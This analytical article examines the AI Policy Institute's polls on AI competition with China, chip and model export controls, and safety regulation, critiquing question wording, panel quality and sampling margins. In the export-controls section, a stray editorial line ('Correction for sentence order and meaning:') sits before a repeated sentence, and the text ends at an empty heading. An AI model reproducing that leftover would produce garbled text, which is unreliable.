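# AI Policy Institute polls on China, open-weight models and AI competition

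## The AI Policy Institute and how it polls

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) is an American nonprofit that polls voters about artificial intelligence and argues for caution in developing it. Daniel Colson, who had co-founded the financial technology company Reserve, launched it in August 2023 and still directs it. AIPI has asked voters whether the United States should race China to build powerful AI, whether American companies should be allowed to sell AI chips and models to rival countries, and whether developers should publish their most powerful models for anyone to use. It is still polling, and its latest listed releases include one on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge that President Trump and six AI companies signed.

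### Aims, money and a sister organization

AIPI said from the start that it wanted to change policy. In its launch statement, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, its founders argued that politicians have an incentive to follow voters, and that most voters want AI slowed and regulated. Repeatedly polling voters to show this majority would therefore give lawmakers a reason to act. The founders wanted an organization to "gauge and shape public opinion" and to "pressure lawmakers to take action." They also conceded a weakness in the plan, that voters then cared less about AI than about other political issues.

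AIPI has since toned down its self-description and now presents itself as an independent research organization, although its appeal to donors on Manifund, a fundraising website, is closer to its 2023 language. In the appeal, the staff describe a mission "to channel public concern into effective governance," focused mostly on the risk of humanity losing control of AI systems. They also say they give poll results directly to senior policymakers in both parties. They put the 2026 base budget at $3.87 million, about a quarter of it for polling, research and events. Recent income includes grants of $200,000 and $1.435 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

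Colson also founded and directs the AI Policy Network, which the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) describes on its website as "an advocacy and lobbying non-profit." AIPI is a 501(c)(3), the American tax category for charities, and may lobby only within limits, while the Network is a 501(c)(4) and may lobby freely. Jeffrey Starr, chief operating officer of both, wrote in *Support the AI Policy Network for AGI preparedness lobbying*, a 2025 funding appeal, that AIPI supports the Network's efforts as well as working as a survey firm. Mark Beall is president of AIPI and runs the Network's government affairs. *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), an AIPI release of its own polling, quotes him under his Network title. So the people who write the poll questions work closely with people who lobby on the results. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, but it is a good reason to read the wording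 of the questions first.

### The vocabulary of the polls

An AI model's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Some developers keep the weights private and let customers use the model only through a website or a paid connection. Others publish the weights, making an open-weight model that anyone can run on their own computers or train further. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) calls these models "open source" in its poll questions. In a note to its September 2023 release, *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*, the pollsters explained that they expected few respondents to know what weights are and accepted some loss of precision so that more people would understand the question.

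Export controls are government limits on selling or sending goods, software or technology abroad. In AI they apply mainly to advanced chips and the machines that make them, and some proposals would extend them to models. A government can stop a shipment of chips, but it can do little to restrict access to an open-weight model whose weights are already on the internet.

Many of the questions concern the argument that American regulation could give China the advantage in AI. Technology executives and lobbyists have repeatedly issued this warning, as TIME reported when it published AIPI's June 2024 poll. The argument is that safety tests and licensing take American companies time and money, that Chinese developers would not face the same delays and expenses, and that whoever builds the most capable systems first gains an economic and military edge. AIPI asks voters whether they accept this reasoning,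 and Colson has used the answers to argue that they don't.

### From a web panel to a percentage

The polling company YouGov fielded AIPI's first two surveys, in July and September 2023. AIPI later ran its own. For its June 2026 survey, reported in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), AIPI recruited respondents through Cint Exchange, a marketplace that connects pollsters with opt-in web panels, which are pools of people who have signed up to take surveys, usually for a small reward. The main alternative is a probability-based panel, which the Pew Research Center (2023) defines as one recruited by random sampling from a database that includes most of the population. People can't volunteer for these panels, and they cost far more to run.

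People who sign up for surveys don't match the electorate, so AIPI weights its respondents, counting some more than others. In June 2026 it weighted them by gender, race, education, age and 2024 presidential vote. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), which breaks the results down by group, shows how much the weighting changed the sample. Only 55 of the 1,007 respondents, about 5%, were Hispanic, so AIPI counted each roughly twice on average to raise the group's share to 11%. It gave the 185 Black respondents, 18% of the sample, a weight of about 0.6 each, which lowered their share to 11%.

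At the same stage, AIPI gives less weight to respondents who fail attention checks, but it still counts their answers. These checks are questions with an obvious right answer, meant to catch people who click without reading.

Most of AIPI's policy questions are forced choices, in which respondents pick one of two positions or say they are not sure. For instance, the AI Policy Institute (2025) presented the argument that cybersecurity requirements would protect vital systems from adversaries like China and the argument that they would be burdensome and deter innovation, then asked which side respondents agreed with more. Respondents favored the supporters' side by 64% to 15%. In other questions, AIPI describes one proposal, gives one sentence each to the views of supporters and critics, and asks whether respondents support or oppose it.

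To its credit, AIPI publishes toplines, which list each question with the share giving each answer, and usually crosstabs as well. Readers can therefore check a press release against the question wording. It is sometimes worth comparing AIPI's own pages too. Its homepage gives the share of voters who prefer to slow AI development as 82%, while its 2023 launch statement gives 72%. Both give the share who prefer to speed it up as 8%.

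Seven surveys supply most of the evidence on China, exports and open release. One of them, the AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Survey*, is dated May 3 with no year, but it must be from 2024. AIPI ran its first poll in July 2023, which rules out May 2023. One question refers to chip controls that the Biden administration brought in "last year," which fits the tightened rules of October 2023. The weights also use the 2020 election, as one would expect before November 2024. The January 2026 survey appears in the AI Policy Institute's *Generic Toplines* (2026), and the last of the seven appears in the AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026).

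| Dates | Fielded by | Interviews | Population | Margin of error (points) | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2–6, 2023 | YouGov, for the AI Policy Institute | 1,118 | US voters | ±3.2 | 938 |
| May 3, 2024 | AI Policy Institute | 1,053 | US respondents | ±4.9 | 400 |
| Late June 2024 | AIPI, as reported by TIME | 1,040 | Americans | ±3.4 | 831 |
| January 19–21, 2025 | AI Policy Institute | 1,228 | US respondents | ±3.5 | 784 |
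| January 17–21, 2026 | AI Policy Institute | 2,830 | Likely voters in ten toss-up House districts | ±2.4 | 1,667 |
| June 10–11, 2026 | AI Policy Institute | 1,007 | US likely voters | ±4.2 | 544 |
| June 18, 2026 | AI Policy Institute | 1,023 | US likely voters | ±3.9 | 631 |

### How many people a poll is worth

The last column follows from the one before it. If a pollster draws n people at random and about half give some answer, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 / n), or 0.98 / √n. Turning this around gives the effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen people who would produce the margin AIPI reports:

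effective sample = (0.98 / margin)²

AIPI interviewed 1,053 people in May 2024, but the poll's margin of error of 4.9 points is what an unweighted random sample of (0.98 / 0.049)² = 400 people would give. For the June 10–11, 2026 poll of 1,007 people, the margin of 4.2 points corresponds to a sample of (0.98 / 0.042)², or about 544. Weighting reduces precision because when some answers count double and others barely count, a few people can move the result.

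The precision lost to weighting hardly matters for a national majority of 60% or 70%, but it matters a good deal for the party breakdowns that AIPI uses to claim bipartisan agreement. The June 10–11 sample had 362 Democrats, 339 Republicans and 305 independents. If weighting reduced each group by the same proportion, the effective sizes were about 196, 183 and 165, with margins of roughly ±7, ±7 and ±8 points. The 55 Hispanic voters had an effective size of about 30 and a margin near ±18. The AI Policy Institute's *Export Control Crosstabs* (2026) lists party groups of 371, 337 and 314 for June 18, which have slightly smaller margins of ±6.5 to ±7. In May 2024, if each party group made up about a third of the sample, the margin for each was around ±8.5.

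A gap between two parties is even less certain, because both numbers can be off. In June 2026, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, a result AIPI listed under the heading "Partisan differences are negligible." That five-point gap is uncertain by about seven points either way, so Republican support could be anywhere from about two points higher than Democratic support to twelve points lower. The figures safely show large majorities in both parties, but they are too imprecise to establish that the parties are nearly identical. The AP-NORC Center (2026), which polls a random sample, prints the margin of error for each party on the first page of its results (±5.9 for 412 Republicans and ±5.8 for 486 Democrats in its May survey). AIPI notes only that subgroups carry wider margins.

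### Doubts about the panel, and the YouGov re-run

All these margins account only for chance. They assume that, after weighting, the people on the panel resemble those who would never join one. Weighting can correct the share of graduates or Trump voters in the sample, but not differences between graduates who take online surveys for rewards and graduates who don't. Those two groups could well differ on a question about technology.

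Some panelists also don't answer sincerely. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested ways of catching them in an opt-in survey of 11,114 American adults for the Pew Research Center. Trap questions about things almost nobody has done flagged 18% of the sample; one respondent in ten claimed to have visited the International Space Station. Removing everyone flagged cut the share who answered "yes" to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions from 7% to 1%, and the share of nonsensical or otherwise problematic written answers from 12% to 7%. Checks of this kind therefore help, but Mercer warns that many ordinary attention checks miss most bogus respondents and wrongly flag some genuine ones. The quality of AIPI's checks is hard to judge because its 2026 methodology section omits both the checks themselves and the size of the penalty for failing them.

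Courtney Kennedy, who heads survey methods at the Pew Research Center, explains in *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling’s future?* that bogus respondents tend to answer "yes" or "approve." This should inflate AIPI's agree-or-disagree and support-or-oppose results more than its forced choices between two policies, which have no "yes" option. Kennedy says opt-in polls may come close to random samples when measuring the opinion of all adults on a given topic, and that the serious errors appear in results for young adults and estimates of rare behavior.

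AIPI responds to doubts about its panel by citing a 2023 validation study. It paid YouGov to ask a set of its questions again, with the same wording and target population, and reported that the results "tracked closely across items." AIPI's account of the study in its June 2026 report does not list the questions or give any figures, so readers cannot use it to check how closely the results matched.

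Even if the study is accurate, it compares one opt-in panel with another. YouGov invites respondents individually from among its registered users, which gives it more control than an open link would. But those users are also volunteers. YouGov (2024), in a methodology statement for another client, describes its panel as opt-in and its rewards as redeemable points. Its results can go wrong in the way Kennedy describes. Good Authority, a political science site, recounts that a YouGov poll for The Economist in December 2023 found striking levels of Holocaust denial among people under 30, while a random-sample survey by Pew a few months later did not. The re-run is decent evidence that AIPI's cheaper panel was not producing unusual results for commercial online polling in 2023. It is much weaker evidence about 2026, now that one person can use AI to fill in hundreds of surveys. Since YouGov used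 AIPI's wording, any slant in the questions would have affected both sets of answers equally.

### Doubts about the questions, and the joint poll on SB 1047

The wording is a more serious concern. AIPI develops and reviews its questions internally. It describes its June 2026 forced choices as pairing each option with its strongest objection, and some questions in that survey do present both sides, but others don't. When AIPI asked whether government review of advanced models should be voluntary or required, it described each option neutrally and gave no objection to either; 65% chose required review and 22% voluntary. In the January 2026 House survey, one option was "no regulation," with users bearing all responsibility for illegal activity, and the other was "guardrails" that would stop AI from being used to make bioweapons or from escaping human control. The question mentioned no drawback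 to guardrails. Respondents preferred them by 81% to 8%, and a different result seems very unlikely with that wording.

AIPI's best answer to this is a poll it wrote with an outside researcher. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of large AI models to adopt safety protocols, undergo audits and certify that they complied. Before the joint poll, AIPI's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* found 59% in support and 20% opposed, and its later *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes* found 65% in support and 25% opposed. Critics objected to this kind of research. Colson then wrote a new questionnaire with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center whom AIPI introduced as an "anti-bill economist."

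The two versions clearly differ in the case they made for the bill's opponents. In one of the AI Policy Institute's own earlier questions (2024), opponents accused supporters of fear mongering and complained about red tape and departing companies, with a last line about small and open-source developers. In the joint question, printed in the AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, opponents argued that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI, which they consider essential for competition, innovation and safety research. The supporters' case still cited cyberattacks and biological weapons.

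AIPI polled 1,018 likely California voters on the joint version on September 13 and 14, 2024, again through web panels, with a margin of error of ±3.5 points. Overall, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Support was 68% among Democrats, 58% among independents and 53% among Republicans. These figures are so close to those from AIPI's own version that its wording can hardly have created the majority.

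The supporters' lead was smaller in the follow-up questions, which are quoted less often. When given a fuller set of arguments from each camp, 54% agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. When told which politicians, newspapers, scientists and companies stood on each side, 48% sided with the supporters and 33% with the critics. The lead fell from 37 points to 26 and then to 15. The three questions are not identical, so the fall doesn't precisely measure persuasion, but it suggests that much of the support for an unfamiliar bill was weakly held.

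Ball's participation is evidence of fairness only for the questions Ball helped write, which were about one state bill in one month. AIPI has reported no similar exercise for its questions on racing China, export controls or open-weight models, so readers have to judge the fairness of those questions from their wording.

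## Racing China or taking care: the questions and AIPI's argument

AIPI's case against racing China rests mainly on a poll it ran in late June 2024 and gave to TIME. AIPI asked respondents to choose between "a careful controlled approach" to AI, which meant preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, and moving "as fast as possible" to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. TIME reported that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred the careful approach.

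AIPI also asked voters what the United States should do with its advantage in AI. Half wanted to use it to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and aggressive testing requirements. Another 23% wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage. The remaining 27% picked neither.

### Colson's third path

Colson told TIME that voters don't see stopping AI as an option but think giving the industry free rein is risky. In Colson's reading, they "overwhelmingly want" a "third path, mitigated AI development with guardrails." This is AIPI's answer to the industry's warning about China. If voters in both parties prefer care to speed, lawmakers can regulate without opposing their own party's voters. TIME drew a similar conclusion, writing that a large majority of voters doubted the case for racing ahead without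 domestic regulation and that the bipartisan consensus was "startling."

The 75% figures fit that description. The 50% to 23% result, which came from the question that mentioned China by name, fits it less well because half of voters is not a large majority.

The industry's warning combines a prediction, that rules would slow American companies enough for China to overtake them, with a judgment, that this would be worse than the risks of moving fast. A voter might choose caution because she doubts the prediction, because she rejects the judgment, or because nobody mentioned either one. As TIME describes the options, neither included the possibility that China gets ahead while America takes care. So the answers show which approach voters preferred, but not whether they had considered the race argument and rejected it.

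The careful option also included a national security policy, so someone whose main worry is China could have chosen it as the tougher line on China. AIPI does advocate keeping dangerous tools away from adversaries as part of its approach, and a politician could run on the whole package. But the 75% is support for the package, and some unknown part of it comes from the security policy.

The question about America's advantage has a different flaw. It relied heavily on the assumption that the United States was ahead and could use its position to stop everyone else. If that were true, caution would carry little risk of losing to China, but the two sides disagree about that risk. Few Americans now think their country is ahead. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults in which 12% called the United States more advanced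 in AI and 36% called China more advanced. Another 18% thought the two were about equal, and 33% were unsure. Opinion may have been different two years earlier.

A July 2024 poll put the choice more bluntly. According to *What voters want on AI from Trump* (2024), a POLITICO article, 48% of Trump's voters and 48% of Biden's favored protecting Americans from AI harms over beating China, so the two camps matched again, but at just under half. The same poll offered several levels of regulation. A middle course that added safety rules, in line with Colson's third path, came first with 38%, ahead of the strictest measures at 29%. Another 29% were not sure. Voters most clearly rejected removing all regulations, which only 4% chose.

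### The 2026 questions

AIPI's survey of June 10–11, 2026 is better evidence for the third path because it compared three policies in pairs: no regulation, a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, and mandatory guardrails. AIPI reports that guardrails beat no regulation by 78% to 8% and the ban by 66% to 21%, while the ban beat no regulation by 63% to 17%. The ranking is consistent, with guardrails first and no regulation last. It also qualifies what Colson said in 2024, since most voters preferred a temporary ban to no regulation. AIPI interprets their support for the ban as mostly a rejection of no regulation, which seems right given how few chose the ban over guardrails.

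However, none of the three policies came with a warning about China, such as that Chinese companies might keep building more powerful systems during an American ban. AIPI's own report on the survey mentions this objection, citing the skeptics' view that premature rules would "cede strategic ground to China." Two questions in the survey came closer to raising it.

In one, AIPI told respondents that some leaders in the executive branch wanted the government to focus on helping American AI companies innovate quickly and stay ahead of foreign competitors. It added that some officials had since become concerned about national security risks from models released without review. Respondents preferred a focus on safety review by 69% to 19%. In AIPI's crosstabs, Democrats preferred it by 74% to 18% and Republicans by 62% to 23%.

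This does state the competition argument, but weakly. Foreign competitors appear only in the introduction, as a concern of certain leaders. The option describes avoiding new review requirements and helping American companies develop AI quickly, without mentioning what might happen otherwise. The safety option lists cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks and threats to critical infrastructure. A supporter of racing would surely have asked for a sentence about a Chinese military advantage to balance them.

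The other question asked whether the United States should work with other countries on shared safety standards for advanced AI. Here AIPI included a serious argument from opponents, who said international agreements could constrain American development, give foreign governments influence over American companies, and slow progress "while adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions." Respondents supported cooperation 55% to 26%, with 19% not sure. Republicans supported it 49% to 33%.

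Of the 15 measures that AIPI compares by party in its report, this one had the lowest support among both Democrats and Republicans. The mention of China may have lowered support, but so may the opponents' other arguments, or the fact that the measure was an international agreement rather than a domestic safety test. Distrust of Beijing could also have played a part. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, found that 74% of Americans, including 82% of Republicans, did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI.

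Yet Republicans can be enthusiastic about dealing with China when President Trump does it. In *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House’s AI Oversight Proposals*, Rocco describes a poll of Republican voters by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI safeguards, in which 77% supported Trump directly negotiating a set of AI rules with China. AIPI's own survey on the White House Accord suggests a similar effect, with 88% of Republicans and 60% of Democrats backing a pledge that Trump had signed. However, AIPI's summary of that survey contains no result about China.

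### What other pollsters told voters about the cost

Pollsters with no stake in AIPI's argument have also found majorities for caution, though they differed in how much they told respondents about its possible downsides. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll that contrasted a careful approach with rapid advancement "to stay ahead of countries like China." *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) describes a Gallup survey that asked about keeping safety rules even if development slowed, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a similar condition. The polling firm Change Research went further in its April 2026 survey, asking about caution even if it meant potentially giving up America's lead to China, as Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind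 China)*. America's New Majority Project asked its question twice, before and after raising the prospect of Chinese leadership.

| Survey | Respondents | Stated cost of caution | Caution | Speed, or opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | None | 69% | 19% |
| Balara, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Only implied: speed keeps the US ahead | About 80% | About 20% |
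| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | US adults | Slower development | 80% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | US adults | Slower development | 86% | 9% |
| America's New Majority Project, first asking | Americans | None | 66% | 19% |
| America's New Majority Project, second asking | The same people | China could become the world leader | 50% | 33% |
| Swartz, April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Potentially ceding the lead to China | A majority | Not given |

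The Fox News result is the best outside support for AIPI's 2024 poll. The choice was nearly the same, but the careful option mentioned only managing potential risks to the country, not terrorists or adversaries. The pollsters also drew their sample at random from a national voter file and interviewed most respondents by phone. About 80% still chose care, so neither the security clause nor the opt-in panel can be the main reason for AIPI's 75%.

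AIPI and Fox News got opposite results on age. In AIPI's June 2026 question on foreign competitors, 78% of voters aged 65 and over chose safety review, compared with 55% of those under 35. Fox News found voters under 30 more cautious than those over 65. Some of the difference may come from the questions, since AIPI asked about government review and Fox News about a slower pace. But AIPI's age breakdown deserves little trust, because it had only 215 respondents under 35, for a margin of roughly ±9 points after weighting, and opt-in panels are least reliable for young adults. The Fox News pattern also fits Pew's finding that 56% of people aged 65 and over, but 26% of those under 30, consider American leadership in AI extremely or very important.

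Vigers and Lall found that large majorities in every political group favored maintaining rules (88% of Democrats, and 79% each of Republicans and independents), even though Gallup's question included a trade-off. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, an organization devoted to American technological competitiveness, so a safety group's wording can't explain the result. However, the question asked about "maintaining" unspecified rules, and keeping existing rules may sound more sensible than adding new ones. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 30% wanted American AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Bull (2026) reports that 64% held that view in an AP-NORC poll published in October.

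People who aren't excited about AI can easily accept slower development, though. People who favor racing object to delay because China might take advantage of it, and the surveys that mention this concern give less support to AIPI's argument.

America's New Majority Project measured the effect most directly, because it asked the same people the same question again. Support for limiting rapid development fell from 66% to 50%, and support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose from 19% to 33%, which cut the lead for caution from 47 points to 17. The project's summary gives no date or sample size. It also describes no argument for caution to offset the one about China, so a balanced debate might move opinion less. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) provides some evidence that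 it would. Respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, yet majorities in both parties went on to favor all five regulatory proposals.

Swartz concludes that most voters choose safety even when the cost is falling behind China. The article gives no percentages, so the size of the majority is impossible to judge. It does show a partisan gap. In March 2025, when the stated cost was only that American companies might become less competitive globally, Change Research found that majorities in every party favored stricter rules. In April 2026, when the lead over China was at stake, Swartz says only that more Republicans favored regulation than opposed it.

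A POLITICO poll from September 2026 is harder to reconcile with AIPI's argument. According to *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026), 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping the lead. Perhaps the result differs from Change Research's because "slowing down" makes losing the race sound more certain than "stricter rules" does. Either way, AIPI's majority for caution looks solid only until voters hear that China may win, and its claim that the two parties' voters hold nearly identical views looks even weaker.

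### Wanting to lead and wanting to be careful

Most Americans care about leading in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a survey in which 2,000 people rated the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 to 10. Of these, 72% gave it at least a 6, and 37% gave it a 10. An equal 72% rated their concern about China becoming the leader at 6 or higher. RAND's researchers took this to mean that the public agrees winning the race should be a top national priority.

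That goes too far, for much the same reason that AIPI's reading of its 2024 poll does. RAND asked people to rate a goal without saying what they might have to give up for it, just as AIPI offered caution without mentioning its possible downsides. Pew's scale used labels instead of numbers, and support looks weaker in its results: 43% called leadership extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too or not at all important. Among Republicans, 54% chose one of the top two answers, compared with 34% of Democrats. In all, 77% called leadership at least somewhat important, close to the 79% in Gallup's survey who thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

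By Gallup's figures, at least 59% of adults hold both views, since 80% would keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly and 79% want the most advanced AI (80 + 79 − 100 = 59). In AIPI's June 2026 survey, 71% of voters put keeping AI from America's enemies and maintaining a strategic advantage above giving developers freedom to innovate, and 69% preferred safety review to helping companies develop AI quickly, so at least 40% chose both.

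A voter can value the lead and favor safety rules without contradiction if she thinks the rules are unlikely to shrink it much, or if she fears an uncontrolled AI system more than a Chinese one. She may also doubt that speed keeps a country ahead, since a lead is worth less if a rival can steal the models. Most voters can't estimate how many months a testing requirement would delay developers, and a third of Pew's respondents couldn't say which country was ahead. So their answers depend heavily on whether the pollster gives them an estimate.

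People can also want both without accepting any sacrifice at home, because the United States has less need to hurry if it can hold China back. In Change Research's March 2025 survey, a majority supported maintaining America's lead and slowing China's AI development, and a majority also wanted stricter domestic rules.

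## Export controls and keeping AI from adversaries

To hold China back, AIPI has asked voters about banning exports of AI models, cutting Chinese companies off from rented computing power, and restricting chips and the machines that make them.

Correction for sentence order and meaning:

AIPI has asked voters about banning exports of AI models to China, cutting Chinese companies off from rented computing power, and restricting chips and the machines that make them. In its national polls, 60% to 66% of respondents backed each of these restrictions. An outright ban, a reporting duty for exporters and a bigger role for Congress all got about the same support, even though the policies are very different. Many respondents were probably reacting to the idea of keeping AI from China more than to the particular measure.

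The table's January 2025 figures come from the AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Toplines*, and its figures on three bills before Congress come from the institute's *Export Control Toplines* (2026). The party columns show the share in support.

| Restriction | Survey | Support | Oppose | Dem. | Ind. | Rep. | Opposing argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exports of powerful models | May 2024 | 64% | 13% | 60% | 58% | 76% | Yes |
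| Exports of powerful models | June 2024 | 63% | 14% | 59% | Not given | 73% | Not given |
| Exports of powerful models | January 2025 | 63% | 15% | 62% | 59% | 66% | Yes |
| Cloud computing for Chinese companies | May 2024 | 61% | 10% | 49% | 57% | 76% | Yes |
| AI software and hardware | January 2026, ten House districts | 50% | 23% | 45% | 50% | 55% | Yes |
| AI software and hardware | June 10–11, 2026 | 64% | 16% | 61% | 59% | 72% | Yes |
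| Chips: AI OVERWATCH Act | June 18, 2026 | 66% | 13% | 63% | 61% | 72% | No |
| Chipmaking equipment: MATCH Act | June 18, 2026 | 63% | 14% | 59% | 50% | 77% | No |
| Chips: Chip Security Act | June 18, 2026 | 60% | 15% | 57% | 54% | 68% | No |

### Models and cloud computing

In May 2024 and January 2025, the AI Policy Institute asked whether Congress should make it illegal to export powerful AI models to China and other potential adversaries. Both times, respondents read that supporters consider Chinese access to American models dangerous because China needs American technology to improve its own models and terrorists could use American ones in cyber and biological attacks. They also read that opponents say export controls would threaten innovation, favor large companies over small ones, raise the cost of AI and be hard to enforce without threatening open-weight models. TIME gives only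 the results of the June 2024 version, which were almost identical.

AIPI gave both sides a real argument but worded them differently. It marked the opponents' points as opinion, with "they claim" and "they say." It introduced the supporters' case with "supporters argue," but then stated China's dependence on American technology and the terrorist threat as facts. This wording favors the ban, though probably not by enough to explain a lead of about 50 points.

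Republicans favored the ban more than Democrats did, by 16 points in May 2024 but only 4 in January 2025. The margin of error for each party was roughly ±8.5 points in the first poll and ±6 in the second, so chance alone could account for the change.

AIPI didn't explain what exporting a model means. A developer might send the weights abroad or let foreign customers use the model over the internet, and respondents could have had either in mind. The issue became practical on June 12, 2026, when the US government put Anthropic's two most capable models under export controls. According to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026), the government had never before controlled one of the most advanced models rather than the chips it runs on. It later removed the controls, but the episode left American developers less certain about what they could sell. AIPI had finished a survey the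 day before the government imposed the controls and ran another six days later, but it didn't ask about the Anthropic case.

The May 2024 cloud question was about a gap in the chip rules that lets Chinese companies rent computing power from Google or Amazon without importing chips. Supporters of a restriction wanted to close that gap. Opponents said one would push Chinese companies toward local hardware, speed up Chinese chipmaking and damage business ties. Republicans favored the restriction by 76% to 8% and Democrats by 49% to 12%, the largest party difference in the table and too large to be due to chance. Another 38% of Democrats didn't know.

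### Nvidia's chips and the three bills

Federal policy on chip exports has changed several times, as Feith (2026) recounts in *AI and the American Dream*, a statement to the Senate Banking Committee in favor of tighter controls. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. It allowed them again in July, and in December it approved the H200, which a speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing called six times better than the best chip available to China. The newer Blackwell chips remained blocked, although Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries could apparently buy them until the Commerce Department issued guidance in May 2026.

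The three bills in AIPI's June 18 poll would write stricter rules into law. They had not passed by early December. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move in July to add them to the annual defense bill. On December 3, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker who had to agree. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law.

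AIPI described the AI OVERWATCH Act as strengthening congressional oversight of chip and technology exports to "countries of concern." According to Faisal, the bill would go further by banning sales of Blackwell-class chips to those countries for at least 18 months, giving Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips, and restricting Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centers. Some of these terms may be newer than the poll, but Feith was already describing limits on exporting the most capable chips a week before it. The 66% therefore expressed support for oversight, and AIPI can't assume that they also want a ban.

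AIPI described the MATCH Act as requiring companies in allied countries to follow the same rules as American ones when selling advanced chipmaking equipment to China. This description makes the bill sound simply fair and leaves out the pressure it would put on allies, which voters who dislike such pressure would have wanted to know about. The main companies affected are ASML, which is Dutch, and Tokyo Electron, which is Japanese. The bill would give allied governments 150 days to align their controls, and if they refused, Washington could use its authority over foreign products that rely on American technology.

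The Chip Security Act is meant to stop chip smuggling. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025. The middle estimate equals about a third of the country's computing power. AIPI told voters that the act would require exporters to "add checks" and report signs of diversion. According to Faisal, it would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring.

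### Would opposing arguments have changed the result?

Respondents heard no arguments against any of the three bills. The AI Policy Institute's June 10–11 question about limiting the sharing of AI software and hardware with China, Russia and other adversaries did include critics' warnings that controls could hurt American companies' competitiveness and push other countries to develop their own AI industries. Support was still 64%, about the same as for the bills.

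That is reassuring for the AI Policy Institute, but only suggestive, because the surveys reached different people and a general policy aimed at several adversaries differs from a bill with a name like "Chip Security Act." The comparison question also gives unstable results. When the institute asked it with identical wording in ten toss-up House districts in January 2026, voters supported controls by only 50% to 23%.

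A 14-point difference between samples this large can't be due to chance. The district voters were about as concerned about security in general. On another question with identical wording, 68% of them favored mandatory cybersecurity for AI developers, compared with 70% nationally in June. Question order may be part of the reason for the difference on exports. The export question was the first about AI in January, but in June it followed ten others, most of them about AI's dangers or about safety reviews. Opinion may also have shifted after the spring's news about chip smuggling and the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model.

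AIPI's January 2025 survey allows a better test because the same people answered two questions about mandatory cybersecurity standards. They supported the standards by 68% to 9% when given no arguments, and sided with the supporters by 64% to 15% after reading the arguments for and against. The lead fell by 10 points, and a drop of that size would still leave all three chip bills well ahead.

American Compass' *Disfavored Nation* (2026) also found support for restricting chip sales. It reports a May 2026 YouGov poll that gave 1,000 Americans arguments for selling AI chips to China, for banning sales, and for selling only chips a year or two behind the best. A complete ban was the choice of 58%, while 33% chose selling older chips and 9% chose unrestricted sales. Two-thirds of Republicans and half of Democrats wanted the complete ban. American Compass advocates such a ban, and respondents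 had no "not sure" option, which raises every figure. Still, the poll presented the case for selling fairly, and it persuaded few people to sell the best chips.

Support differs more by age than by party in both organizations' results. In the AI Policy Institute's June 18 crosstabs, support for the three bills ranged from 43% to 52% among voters under 35 and was about 76% among those 65 and over. In the American Compass survey, only 39% of the youngest generation wanted a complete ban. Women were 12 to 16 points less likely than men to support the three bills and more likely to be unsure, but they opposed them about as often (the widest gap was 14% to 12%, on the AI OVERWATCH Act).

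People can support keeping chips from China without wanting a break with China. In the American Compass survey, 66% hoped President Trump would seek a deal to increase economic cooperation, while 12% wanted a hard line that would separate the two economies further.

### How to keep a lead

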